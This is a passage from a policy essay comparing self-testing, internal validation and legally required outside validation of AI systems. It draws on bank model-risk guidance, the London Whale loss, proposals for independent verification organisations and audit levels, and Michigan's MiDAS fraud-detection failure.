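When a system approved by an outside auditor later causes harm, the developer can deflect blame by citing the certificate, and the auditor by citing the limits of the job. BSA worries that a state's endorsement would give auditors credibility with customers and courts regardless of their skill. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act could make matters worse by making licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over the models they audit except for wilful misconduct, so victims could not sue an auditor who carelessly passed a dangerous model. But if auditors were liable, one commenter told NTIA, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, and the fairness of a lending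 system is hard to reduce to one.

Legislators can reduce the problem by stating that an audit does not transfer responsibility. Under SB 813, as BSA describes it, a completed audit would be "relevant" in a lawsuit over harm, so a court would still decide how much weight to give it.

Financial regulators have argued for keeping responsibility within the firm, but they have also questioned human review. In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, said that human oversight of individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). In their view, financial institutions should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they adopted the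 technology.

At the invented bank, the head of lending might hold that responsibility, and would need to know how often the system is wrong, which applicants its errors affect and whether either is changing. The twenty officers could not work this out by reading one file at a time, because patterns such as the three-point gap don't show in single files. The regulators' remarks therefore support making someone accountable for the system, but not relying on case-by-case review to control it. They also leave open who should gather the evidence that person needs.

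A month later, the FSB supplied part of that answer in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation document with no binding force. It describes six forms of human oversight, only one of which has a person approve every decision. The others include a switch to halt the system and a customer's right to appeal. The FSB thinks real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as firms make more use of AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps towards a goal by themselves. Firms and individuals still "retain ultimate accountability" when machines do most of the monitoring, but the FSB also considers it "essential" that testing, evaluation and audit remain independent of the development team. It treats accountability as a reason to have independent checks, although a firm's own staff could carry them out.

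### Liability, contracts and insurance

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and can choose the cheapest effective way. Cato's review describes how disclosure rules could support this incentive. Companies would record the risks they foresaw and their plans to address them, and after an accident regulators would judge whether the company had been negligent. Contracts can add pressure before an accident happens. The FSB suggests that financial firms write audit and information rights into their agreements with AI suppliers. An insurer could charge more to cover an untested system, or refuse to.

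Liability works best when the victim knows about the harm. Someone hit by a delivery robot knows whom to sue, but the 600 applicants who miss out on a favourable recommendation each year are unaware that they have grounds for complaint, so the bank and the developer may never face a claim. Liability is also a weak deterrent to a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company cannot pay more than it has.

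The law on AI liability was unsettled when NTIA reported in 2024, and the agency called for standards on who should be responsible for harm. In its position on SB 813, BSA asks legislators to specify that the absence of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. That is fair if audits are truly voluntary, but it would reduce the legal pressure on companies to commission them.

Contracts depend on what the buyer knows and how much it can demand. At the Bank of England's roundtables, participants complained that negotiations with AI suppliers were slow because some suppliers understood the rules for financial firms better than others. Some participants expected the market to settle on minimum standards. Until then, a large bank can insist on an outside test, but a small credit union may have to accept the supplier's terms. One commenter told NTIA that companies have little incentive to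 commission external audits unless the law or their customers require them.

### The factual claims behind the view

Legislators could meet the objections about small firms and missing standards by exempting some companies or setting a later start date. The rest of the view depends on three claims that evidence can test. The first is that the people overseeing AI systems catch errors often enough to prevent serious harm, which researchers have studied in experiments on reviewers. The second is that developers look hard for faults in their own products and report them candidly, even when a launch date or a large contract is at stake. The third is that outside validators add little to what overseers and developers already find. If outsiders regularly discover serious faults that insiders missed or kept quiet about, the developer's better knowledge of its own system is not enough.

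## The view that a separate team inside the organisation should validate

People who take a middle position agree that developers should not make the final judgement on their own system, but think a separate team inside the same organisation can validate it. Their main precedent is banking, where supervisors have long expected someone other than a model's builder to test the model. At the invented bank, a validation team would do this. It would neither make loans nor have chosen the lending system, and it would report to the head of risk instead of the head of lending.

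### The 2011 guidance and "effective challenge"

The best-known account of this approach is the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates, which includes a system that estimates each loan applicant's chance of default. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Even a sound model can cause harm if it is used in the wrong setting. For example, a lending system that predicts well for salaried workers in a city may fail when the bank opens branches in fishing ports.

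The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. They thought this depended on three things:

- **Incentives.** Validators should generally not be responsible for developing or using the model, and should have no "stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". Their pay and appraisals should reward good criticism.
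- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to take the model apart and enough knowledge of the business to see how people will use it.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and a boss senior enough to make sure that someone acts on the findings.

The agencies were fairly flexible about how banks organised validation. Developers and users could do some of the work, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. Independence was to be "judged by actions and outcomes", and one sign that validators had influence was a record of models that the bank had changed because of validation. But the agencies were firm that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

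The agencies also explained why they would not leave the challenge to a model's users. Users tend to question the parts of a model that affect their own results, and they are less likely to object to an error that works in their favour. A loan officer paid by loan volume would soon complain if the lending system refused good customers, but would have much less reason to complain if it approved too many bad ones.

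### The three parts of validation at the invented bank

SR 11-7 divides validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Validators evaluate conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. The bank's team would ask whether the developer's loan records resemble the bank's own customers, and would learn that most came from people with monthly salaries. It could then run a sensitivity analysis, changing one input to see how the output changes. The team might enter the same applicant twice with an income of $48,000 a year, first paid as $4,000 every month and then as $12,000 a month from May to August. If the model refuses the the second version, the team will have found the deckhand's problem before it affects a real applicant.

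Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank puts the model into use. The team checks that the data feeds still work and that nobody has altered the code without approval, and it compares the system's scores with a benchmark such as a credit bureau's. Agreement with the benchmark is only modest reassurance, since both may make the same error about seasonal pay. The agencies also wanted banks to track overrides, the cases where staff reject the model's output. A validator can use these separate corrections as evidence about the whole system. If loan officers keep approving seasonal workers whom the system would refuse, and those borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else, the model probably needs revision.

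Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the system gave 5,000 past borrowers an average default risk of 4%, which implies 200 defaults, and 290 of them defaulted. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance would typically move the total by about 14, so an excess of 90 is far too large to be luck. The validator would have to allow for recessions, when many borrowers get into trouble together. The method has a serious gap in lending, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Overrides fill a little of that gap, but officers presumably approve the most promising of the applicants the system rejected, so the repayment record of those applicants overstates how well the rest would have repaid.

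None of these tests is certain to reveal the three-point difference in approval rates between the minority and everyone else. A validator has to decide to look for it, and a bank that thinks of model risk mainly as its own financial risk may not look.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and most of the validation methods. But the agencies loosened nearly every expectation about who validates models, when they do it, and what happens afterwards.

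The agencies now say validators need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and have removed the sentence about having no stake in the result. They say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is a smaller change than it looks, because the agencies already judged independence by outcomes in 2011. They still mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups.

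Other changes go further. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval. Validation still generally comes before first use, though a bank with "an urgent business need" may use a model before validation and compensate with limits or closer monitoring. Where validators find serious errors, adjustment or redevelopment "may be warranted", but SR 26-2 omits the earlier instruction to withhold a badly deficient model.

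The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk from adverse consequences to adverse *financial* consequences. For the invented bank, underestimating defaults is clearly a model risk, but depriving 600 minority applicants a year of a favourable recommendation is one only if the bank expects to lose money over it, for instance in court. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues. Lending law still applies, but the new guidance contains nothing about discrimination.

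The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 addressed banks of every size and let small ones do less. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring SR 26-2, but they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Banks had asked for some of this. In a submission to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, supported the principles of the old guidance but complained that supervisors interpreted and applied it inconsistently, and called the resulting lack of clarity a barrier (CBA, 2025). That is a fair complaint about examiners, but it isn't a reason to let banks skip validation altogether without criticism.

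### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or AI agents. The only reason the agencies gave, in a footnote, is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. The guidance applies to the invented lending system if it is a conventional statistical model trained on loan records. It stops applying if the developer rebuilds the system around a language model that reads bank statements and drafts a recommendation, even though the new version would be harder to understand and probably harder to test.

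For systems outside the guidance's scope, the Federal Reserve and its partners wrote only that a bank's existing "risk management and governance practices" should guide its choice of controls. They also planned a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes bankers left to sort out the hardest problems themselves. By contrast, a second American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes the exclusion to how fast the technology is changing, not to a belief that governance is unnecessary.

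The OCC partly filled the gap in November with its framework for examiners. It wrote that uses with higher consequences "may warrant" stronger controls, including "more independent validation". It also advised that the consequences of failure could matter more than technical sophistication, since a simple agent with authority to move money may be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. But the framework sets no expectations for banks. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, and the independence of validation can vary with the stakes, how fast the system changes and how much it relies on outside suppliers.

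Banks will still have to answer questions about their AI. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that federal examiners now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, describes the new questions, document requests and risk tiers that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have received from their umbrella group. Examiners would therefore probably question a large bank that put an unvalidated language model in charge of lending, but it would be hard to point to a rule the bank had broken.

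### How other financial supervisors handle independence

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, made independent validation one of five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect in May 2024. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

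The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists clear accountability and the management of risks across a system's life among their main expectations. Institutions must have their oversight arrangements in place by October 2027 and the life-cycle controls a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reports that the FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 16 October 2026, and that there are still twelve of them.

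| Instrument | Independence of validation | Coverage | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Enough to stay objective | Quantitative models, mainly at banks above $30 billion; no generative or agentic AI | Optional |
| UK, SS1/23 | Expected, from both development and use | All models, including AI, at banks with permission to use their own models for capital; more rigour for higher tiers | Optional, but the PRA can order a bank to commission an outside expert's review |
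| Canada, E-23 | Expected, from development | Models, including AI, at federally regulated banks and insurers; more rigour for higher risk ratings | Optional |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | In proportion to risk; in a 2024 MAS review, banks commonly used independent validators for higher-risk AI | All AI at all financial institutions | Institutions stay accountable for AI from outside suppliers |
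| FSB sound practices | Testing, evaluation and audit independent of the development team, in the June draft | AI at financial institutions; not binding | Optional |

In the UK and Canada, as in the United States, the usual validator is therefore an employee. Regulators disagree more about generative AI. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes credit recommendations can fall under SS1/23 in the UK but outside SR 26-2 in the US. MAS also covers generative AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. The US agencies say they are waiting because the technology is changing quickly, which is equally true in the UK and Singapore.

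### Whether bank validation changes decisions

Public evidence on this is thin because banks and their supervisors keep validation reports confidential. The public rarely learns of a successful validation, but a failure can end up in a Senate report, and the best-documented case is a failure.

In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase that invested the bank's surplus deposits was exceeding its limit on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A member of the unit had built a new VaR model, which a separate team, the Model Review Group, approved at the end of the month. The unit's reported VaR halved, from $132 million to $66 million. The unit was back within its limit and kept adding to its positions in credit derivatives, which were so large that other traders nicknamed one of the unit's London traders the "London Whale". The positions lost at least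 $6.2 billion that year, according to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

According to the bank's own inquiry, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), the approved model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. The modeller meant one formula to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. Every movement therefore looked half its real size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the sheet recorded a change of about 4.8% instead of 9.5%. This understated the market's volatility and lowered the VaR.

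The reviewers had noticed that the manual process was prone to error. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the unit would automate the calculations, but nobody made sure that it did. They did little back-testing of their own. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the unit, which was over its limit, was pressing for approval.

SR 11-7 was nine months old by then, and JPMorgan had the separate team it called for. The reviewers were competent enough to see the weak point, but they lacked influence and the time to recalculate a few figures independently, a check that would probably have exposed the faulty formula. The model did not cause the loss by itself. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, so managers had plenty of other warnings, and they might have explained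 away a correct VaR too.

Broader evidence comes from Europe, where banks may use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. EU law already required them to validate those models independently of development. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, and its corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure on which capital requirements are based, by about €275 billion, or 12%. Some of that increase came from the central bank applying one reading of the rules where national supervisors had applied several, and some of the faults may have been known inside the banks. Even so, internal validators had missed many faults or had not got them fixed. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks' models systematically understated the risk of their loans, and did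 so more at banks with more to gain, a pattern that random mistakes wouldn't produce.

### Carrying the model over to AI companies

The researcher Jonas Schuett has made the most detailed case for copying these structures at AI companies. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies a scheme that banks and many other large companies already use. In the first line, the people who build and run a product manage its risks. In the second, risk and compliance specialists set methods and challenge the first line's judgements. The third line, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

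*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Schuett expects them to find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture than executives might, and offer whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on its staff's ability to recognise bad practices. The paper presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may well not be sufficient.

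An AI company with only an internal audit function would have no independent validation. In banks, validators usually sit in the second line and test the model, while internal audit checks whether they tested it rigorously. SR 26-2 keeps that division, under which auditors generally do not repeat the validators' work. The AI company would also need a second-line team with the computing power and expertise to run its own tests, for example for dangerous biological knowledge, and the authority to delay a launch.

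Such a team would have advantages over an outside validator. It could test unfinished versions of a model during training, look at internal records without negotiating a contract, and retest the model the day after an update. An outsider who comes once a year sees only one version of a product that may change every few weeks.

These advantages shrink when the organisation bought its AI from a supplier. The US agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a supplier's code, data or methodology. The invented bank's validators are independent of the software company but may know little about how its product works. A validation team at the software company could know everything about the product, but it would share an employer with the people who built it. The access argument is therefore strongest for validation inside the developer, where validators are least independent.

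The bank precedent also applies less well when a model's mistakes mainly harm people outside the organisation. In 2011 the agencies argued for objective validation on the ground that model risk "is ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". If the lending system underestimates defaults, the bank loses money, so its executives have good reason to want an accurate assessment even when the head of lending does not. They have less reason to want one of how the system treats the 600 minority applicants, because the applicants themselves bear the harm from those mistakes. Much of the harm that people fear from the most capable AI models, such as damage from a cyberattack that a model helped with, would also fall mainly on people outside the company.

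Bank validators also have some outside support, because examiners can ask to see their reports and find out what management did about them. US supervisors now have less guidance to enforce, however. An internal team at an AI company could have the same expertise and access to the board. But if the board decided to launch despite the team's objections, the team would have no comparable supervisor to turn to unless the law provided one.

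## The view that the law should require outside validation

Supporters of outside validation want developers to keep testing their systems and people to keep overseeing them. They also want the law to require testing of the riskier systems by someone whom neither the developer nor the deployer controls. At the invented bank, an outside validator would run the lending system on the bank's own applicant records and report to somebody besides the bank, such as its supervisor.

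### Why supporters distrust self-testing

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) set out the original argument in *Outsider Oversight*, when most policy proposals on auditing algorithms left companies to commission, pay for and control the audits. One of their main concerns was conflict of interest. For example, HireVue, which sells hiring software, controlled the scope of a consulting firm's audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Raji and colleagues also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias.

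A developer can mislead people without suppressing a warning or lying. Suppose the company behind the lending system tests it on ten separate samples of 2,000 applications, each with 400 from the minority. The true gap in approval rates is three percentage points, but in samples that small, the gap disappears or reverses by chance about one time in seven. The chance is better than three in four that at least one of the ten samples shows no gap, and the company could truthfully publish only that one.

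In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves, and that commercial pressure can lead a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. A separate validation team like those in banks would help against groupthink, but its members would still work for a company with a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues also give an economic reason for wanting every company to take part. A careful developer pays more for safety work, while a careless rival can make similar claims for less, and customers can't tell the two apart. The careless company is the most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

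The people a system affects, such as the home-loan borrowers in Kim and Eisler's example, usually can't check it themselves. They can't rely on the developer's customers to check it for them either. Raji and colleagues observe that a company selling software to police forces will naturally put the needs of the police first, although residents may want something different.

Supporters also point to other industries. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, ten of which use third-party auditors. Their examples include children's products, company accounts and nursing homes. Every scheme gives auditors some access to confidential information, which outsiders who study AI products have struggled to get. These precedents show that legislators often decided self-certification was inadequate, in many cases only after a disaster. They are weaker evidence that outside validation of AI would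 work, because a laboratory that tests a toy for lead can compare the result with a legal limit, and few AI systems have an equivalent limit.

The argument gained influence in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in January Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit based on the principle that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. However, developers choose whether to take part in CAISI's tests.

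*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. Such a body would be separate from each developer, but if the developers ran it, it would share their interest in tests they can pass. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, for placing oversight outside the labs instead of in an industry-run body.

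### Licensed bodies, company audits and public testing

Supporters disagree about who should do the validation. The policy organisation Fathom favours independent verification organisations (IVOs). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these as licensed, independent and led by experts. A public authority would typically decide who qualifies, while private organisations would hire the experts and do the testing. The state could then supervise a lot of testing with a fairly small staff.

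California enacted SB 813 in September 2026 but left the use of an IVO voluntary, so a legislator can support IVOs and still oppose compulsory validation. An IVO's check amounts to validation if its criteria suit the system's intended use. If the criteria are only the developer's own promises, an IVO could approve a lending system that meets them all and still refuses the deckhand a loan.

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies. They focus on frontier developers, which they define as those whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine how a company makes safety decisions and how it uses its models internally, since even an unreleased model can cause harm.

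Such audits could vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. If a developer says it removed instructions for making biological weapons from its training data, an auditor at a low level might read the developer's account and test the finished model with questions. At a higher level, the auditor might search the training data and interview the staff who filtered it. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer.

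Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should start at AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, and that the companies with the strongest models should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Someone who suspects an AI company of lying therefore can't yet get an audit that would show whether it is. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their underlying assumptions stop being true, which can happen within days or weeks.

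MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI has run a pilot with Google in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, and so could not train a model on them. AVERI also endorsed the Illinois audit bill, which became law in July 2026. Brundage and colleagues' proposal excludes companies that only deploy other firms' models, so it would not cover the invented bank. They argue that a safety improvement at the developer benefits every product built on its model, but accept that high-risk uses need separate assessments.

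A public authority could also do the testing itself, as government inspectors do in nursing homes. It would have no client to please, and the law could let it order a system withdrawn. Stan Karanasios, an information systems professor, wants an international body modelled on the agencies for aviation and nuclear energy, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026). Karanasios expects any such body to be imperfect but prefers it to "merely trusting AI firms to do the right thing".

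Public testers can miss things too. Raji and colleagues note that NIST tested facial recognition products regularly for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after outside researchers published their own audit. It then found that some products misidentified Asian and African American faces as much as 100 times as often as those of white men. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, staff and speed.

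### Validating a use instead of a brand

Kalkar and colleagues accept the case for IVOs but think supporters have paid too little attention to what an IVO should assess. They argue that a finding should apply to one version of a system, in one setting, for a stated purpose. A good result should not carry over automatically to another customer, a different group of users or an updated version. The record should list the permitted and excluded uses, the people affected, the input data, the decisions left to humans and anything the validator did not examine.

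A validator might find that version 4 of the lending system works for personal loans to the bank's current customers. That finding would no longer apply if the bank opened branches in fishing ports or began using the system for small-business loans. The developer also could not advertise the product as "independently validated" to a credit union with different members.

Many AI tools would need no outside validation. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that one employer uses to screen job applicants and another uses to draft emails. Only the screening may need an IVO. They want legislators to set the criteria, including how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, whether those people can contest a decision, and whether an existing regulator can assess the system. They agree with opponents of a general mandate that the developer's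 own tests can be enough where the risk is low.

Limiting findings to one version and one use makes them more accurate but expensive to keep current. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. A bank that rebuilt its lending system on each new model would need about six reviews a year. A validator could reduce the work by repeating only the tests that an update might affect, though choosing those tests takes judgement. The expense of repeated reviews strengthens the cost objection for small deployers and is a good reason to limit the requirement to serious uses.

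Kalkar and colleagues also insist that a validator must be free to report "insufficient evidence". If the validator can only pass or fail a system, a developer may gain by withholding information, because a validator with no proof of a fault may feel obliged to pass the system. Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), in a study for a Virginia legislative commission that Kalkar and colleagues quote, say that a validator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the report would separate what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess.

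This works only if the finding has consequences. Kalkar and colleagues leave those to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. If a bank could launch the lending system as easily after a finding of "insufficient evidence" as after a pass, the developer would still have a reason to withhold data. A law would need to count missing evidence against release, at least for the uses where errors do the most harm.

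Kalkar and colleagues also want the validator to write down the question, methods and required evidence before testing begins, and to justify any later change. This would prevent the selective reporting in the ten-sample example, because a reader could see that the plan called for ten samples and the report contained one.

### Everyday harms and catastrophic risk

Kalkar and colleagues object mainly that current proposals serve frontier developers and focus on catastrophe. In their table of eight US state laws and federal proposals, the three that would require companies to be audited all deal with frontier developers and catastrophic risk, so none of them would help the 600 minority applicants at the invented bank. The other five set up voluntary licences, a pilot, a register of auditors or a study. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government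 would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

They also worry that developers shape the questions, methods and access even when the evaluators are formally independent. Evaluators could then become very good at answering developers' questions but be of little use to a hospital or school that wants to know whether a product suits its patients or pupils. Two of the authors run a project that develops methods for evaluating AI in real use, so they would probably benefit from the wider remit they recommend, but their description of the laws is accurate.

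There are reasonable arguments for focusing on frontier developers. Liability is a weak deterrent to the largest disasters, and a handful of developers is easier to supervise than thousands of deployers. Some dangers also exist before anyone has chosen a use for a model. A model that can plan a cyberattack is dangerous if stolen, whatever its developer intended. Kalkar and colleagues allow for validating a model before release, so their disagreement with Brundage and colleagues is mostly about priorities.

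Those priorities matter because, as Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, too few people have the skills to staff the IVOs that a strong regime would need, and training more may take longer than many expect. But the two kinds of validation need partly different experts. Testing a lending system for unequal treatment takes a statistician, a lending specialist and the bank's data, none of which would be much help in testing a model's knowledge of viruses. A legislature could therefore require both kinds without drawing every expert away from one of them.

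### How an outside check can mislead

Some critics fear that outside validation will make people feel safer than they are. Scholl made this case in the newsletter Transformer in July 2026, citing credit rating agencies as a warning. As Kalkar and colleagues summarise it, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, investors relied on those ratings, and both the securities and the ratings collapsed with the housing market.

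The comparison is worrying because the agencies were nominally independent. Investors would have distrusted a bank's praise for its own securities, but they trusted an official-looking rating more than it deserved. People could also place too much trust in a weak AI audit. The invented bank might reduce its own testing because a licensed IVO had approved the product, and its supervisor might ask fewer questions. Preventing the company from choosing its auditor would stop it from shopping around, but an auditor whom nobody has bribed or pressured can still be wrong. Scholl's warning therefore applies to any certificate that people read as a general assurance of safety.

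Kalkar and colleagues propose a public statement of each evaluation's scope and limits. Current practice falls well short of that. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. Better reports would help regulators and large buyers, but many customers will only see the word "verified". Even Apollo Research, which evaluates models itself, lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the possible risks of auditing in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*.

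The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more broadly that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on audits of hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Supporters have to concede that a law can require an outside audit and achieve very little.

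Companies can also exploit the narrow scope of a test. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a civil-liberties group's test method. The claim did not cover whether the company had obtained its photographs lawfully, which was the subject of several legal actions.

The center is also concerned about who the evaluators are. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it warns of an intellectual "monoculture", because many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with the staff of frontier companies. Suppose the developer's testers and the outside testers each catch 80% of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the faults get past both, but if the outsiders think and test exactly as the developer does, 20% do, the same as with no outside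 testers. Separate pay and a separate employer do not solve this problem. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixed teams that include specialists in the field where the AI will be used and, where relevant, people from the affected community.

An audit may also start too late to question a system's purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recall a US algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it. This is a good criticism of verification,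 but a validator would have had to ask whether the algorithm found the patients who most needed care, which is how outside researchers found the fault.

Even a well-designed requirement can't remove every difficulty. The companion explainer to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The center also expects third parties to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise than internal reviews do. It therefore criticizes careless requirements without opposing outside assessment.

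### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan has had both a system that nobody checked properly and outside auditors who could not get the data they needed. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account. MiDAS automatically made a finding of fraud against anyone who missed the ten-day deadline or chose certain answers. Penalties could reach four times the benefits, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds without first holding a hearing.

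*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that no human took part in these decisions until August 2015. It says the state's Auditor General reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings, 93% of which did not involve actual fraud. The legal scholar Gilman says more than 40,000 people were accused over two years. One of them, Carmelita Colvin, received a demand for over $13,000 and did not realise that thousands of others were in the same position, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). In 2024 the state settled a class action for $20 million, an average of less than $7,000 for each of about 3,000 claimants.

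These errors were so common that the agency could have found them without an outsider. A caseworker checking a random sample of 20 fraud findings would have expected to find about 19 wrong. A person deciding each case or an internal team with the power to switch the system off might have prevented many of the errors. But the agency was demanding penalties from the people it accused, so it had less reason than an outsider to look for mistakes. The Michigan case also supports Kalkar and colleagues' complaint about catastrophic-risk thresholds. If all roughly 20,000 people in the reviewed cases had faced a demand as large as Colvin's, the total would have been about $270 million, far below the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft.

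Escher, Banovic and Green (2026) use Michigan's experience to argue that policies on algorithm audits rest on false assumptions about public-sector systems. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary of their findings, the agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to handle requests for data. When the Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely information, which impeded later audits. The auditors were independent and worked for the state, but still could not get reliable evidence. A law that only orders an audit depends on the deployer being able to extract the necessary records from a system that someone else built.

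In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency objected to how the auditors had portrayed it. It said that its new leadership had addressed recommendations before the latest findings came out, and that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to pay claims quickly during the pandemic. Considering this context may be fair to the managers, but it would not make unreliable data more useful to an auditor.

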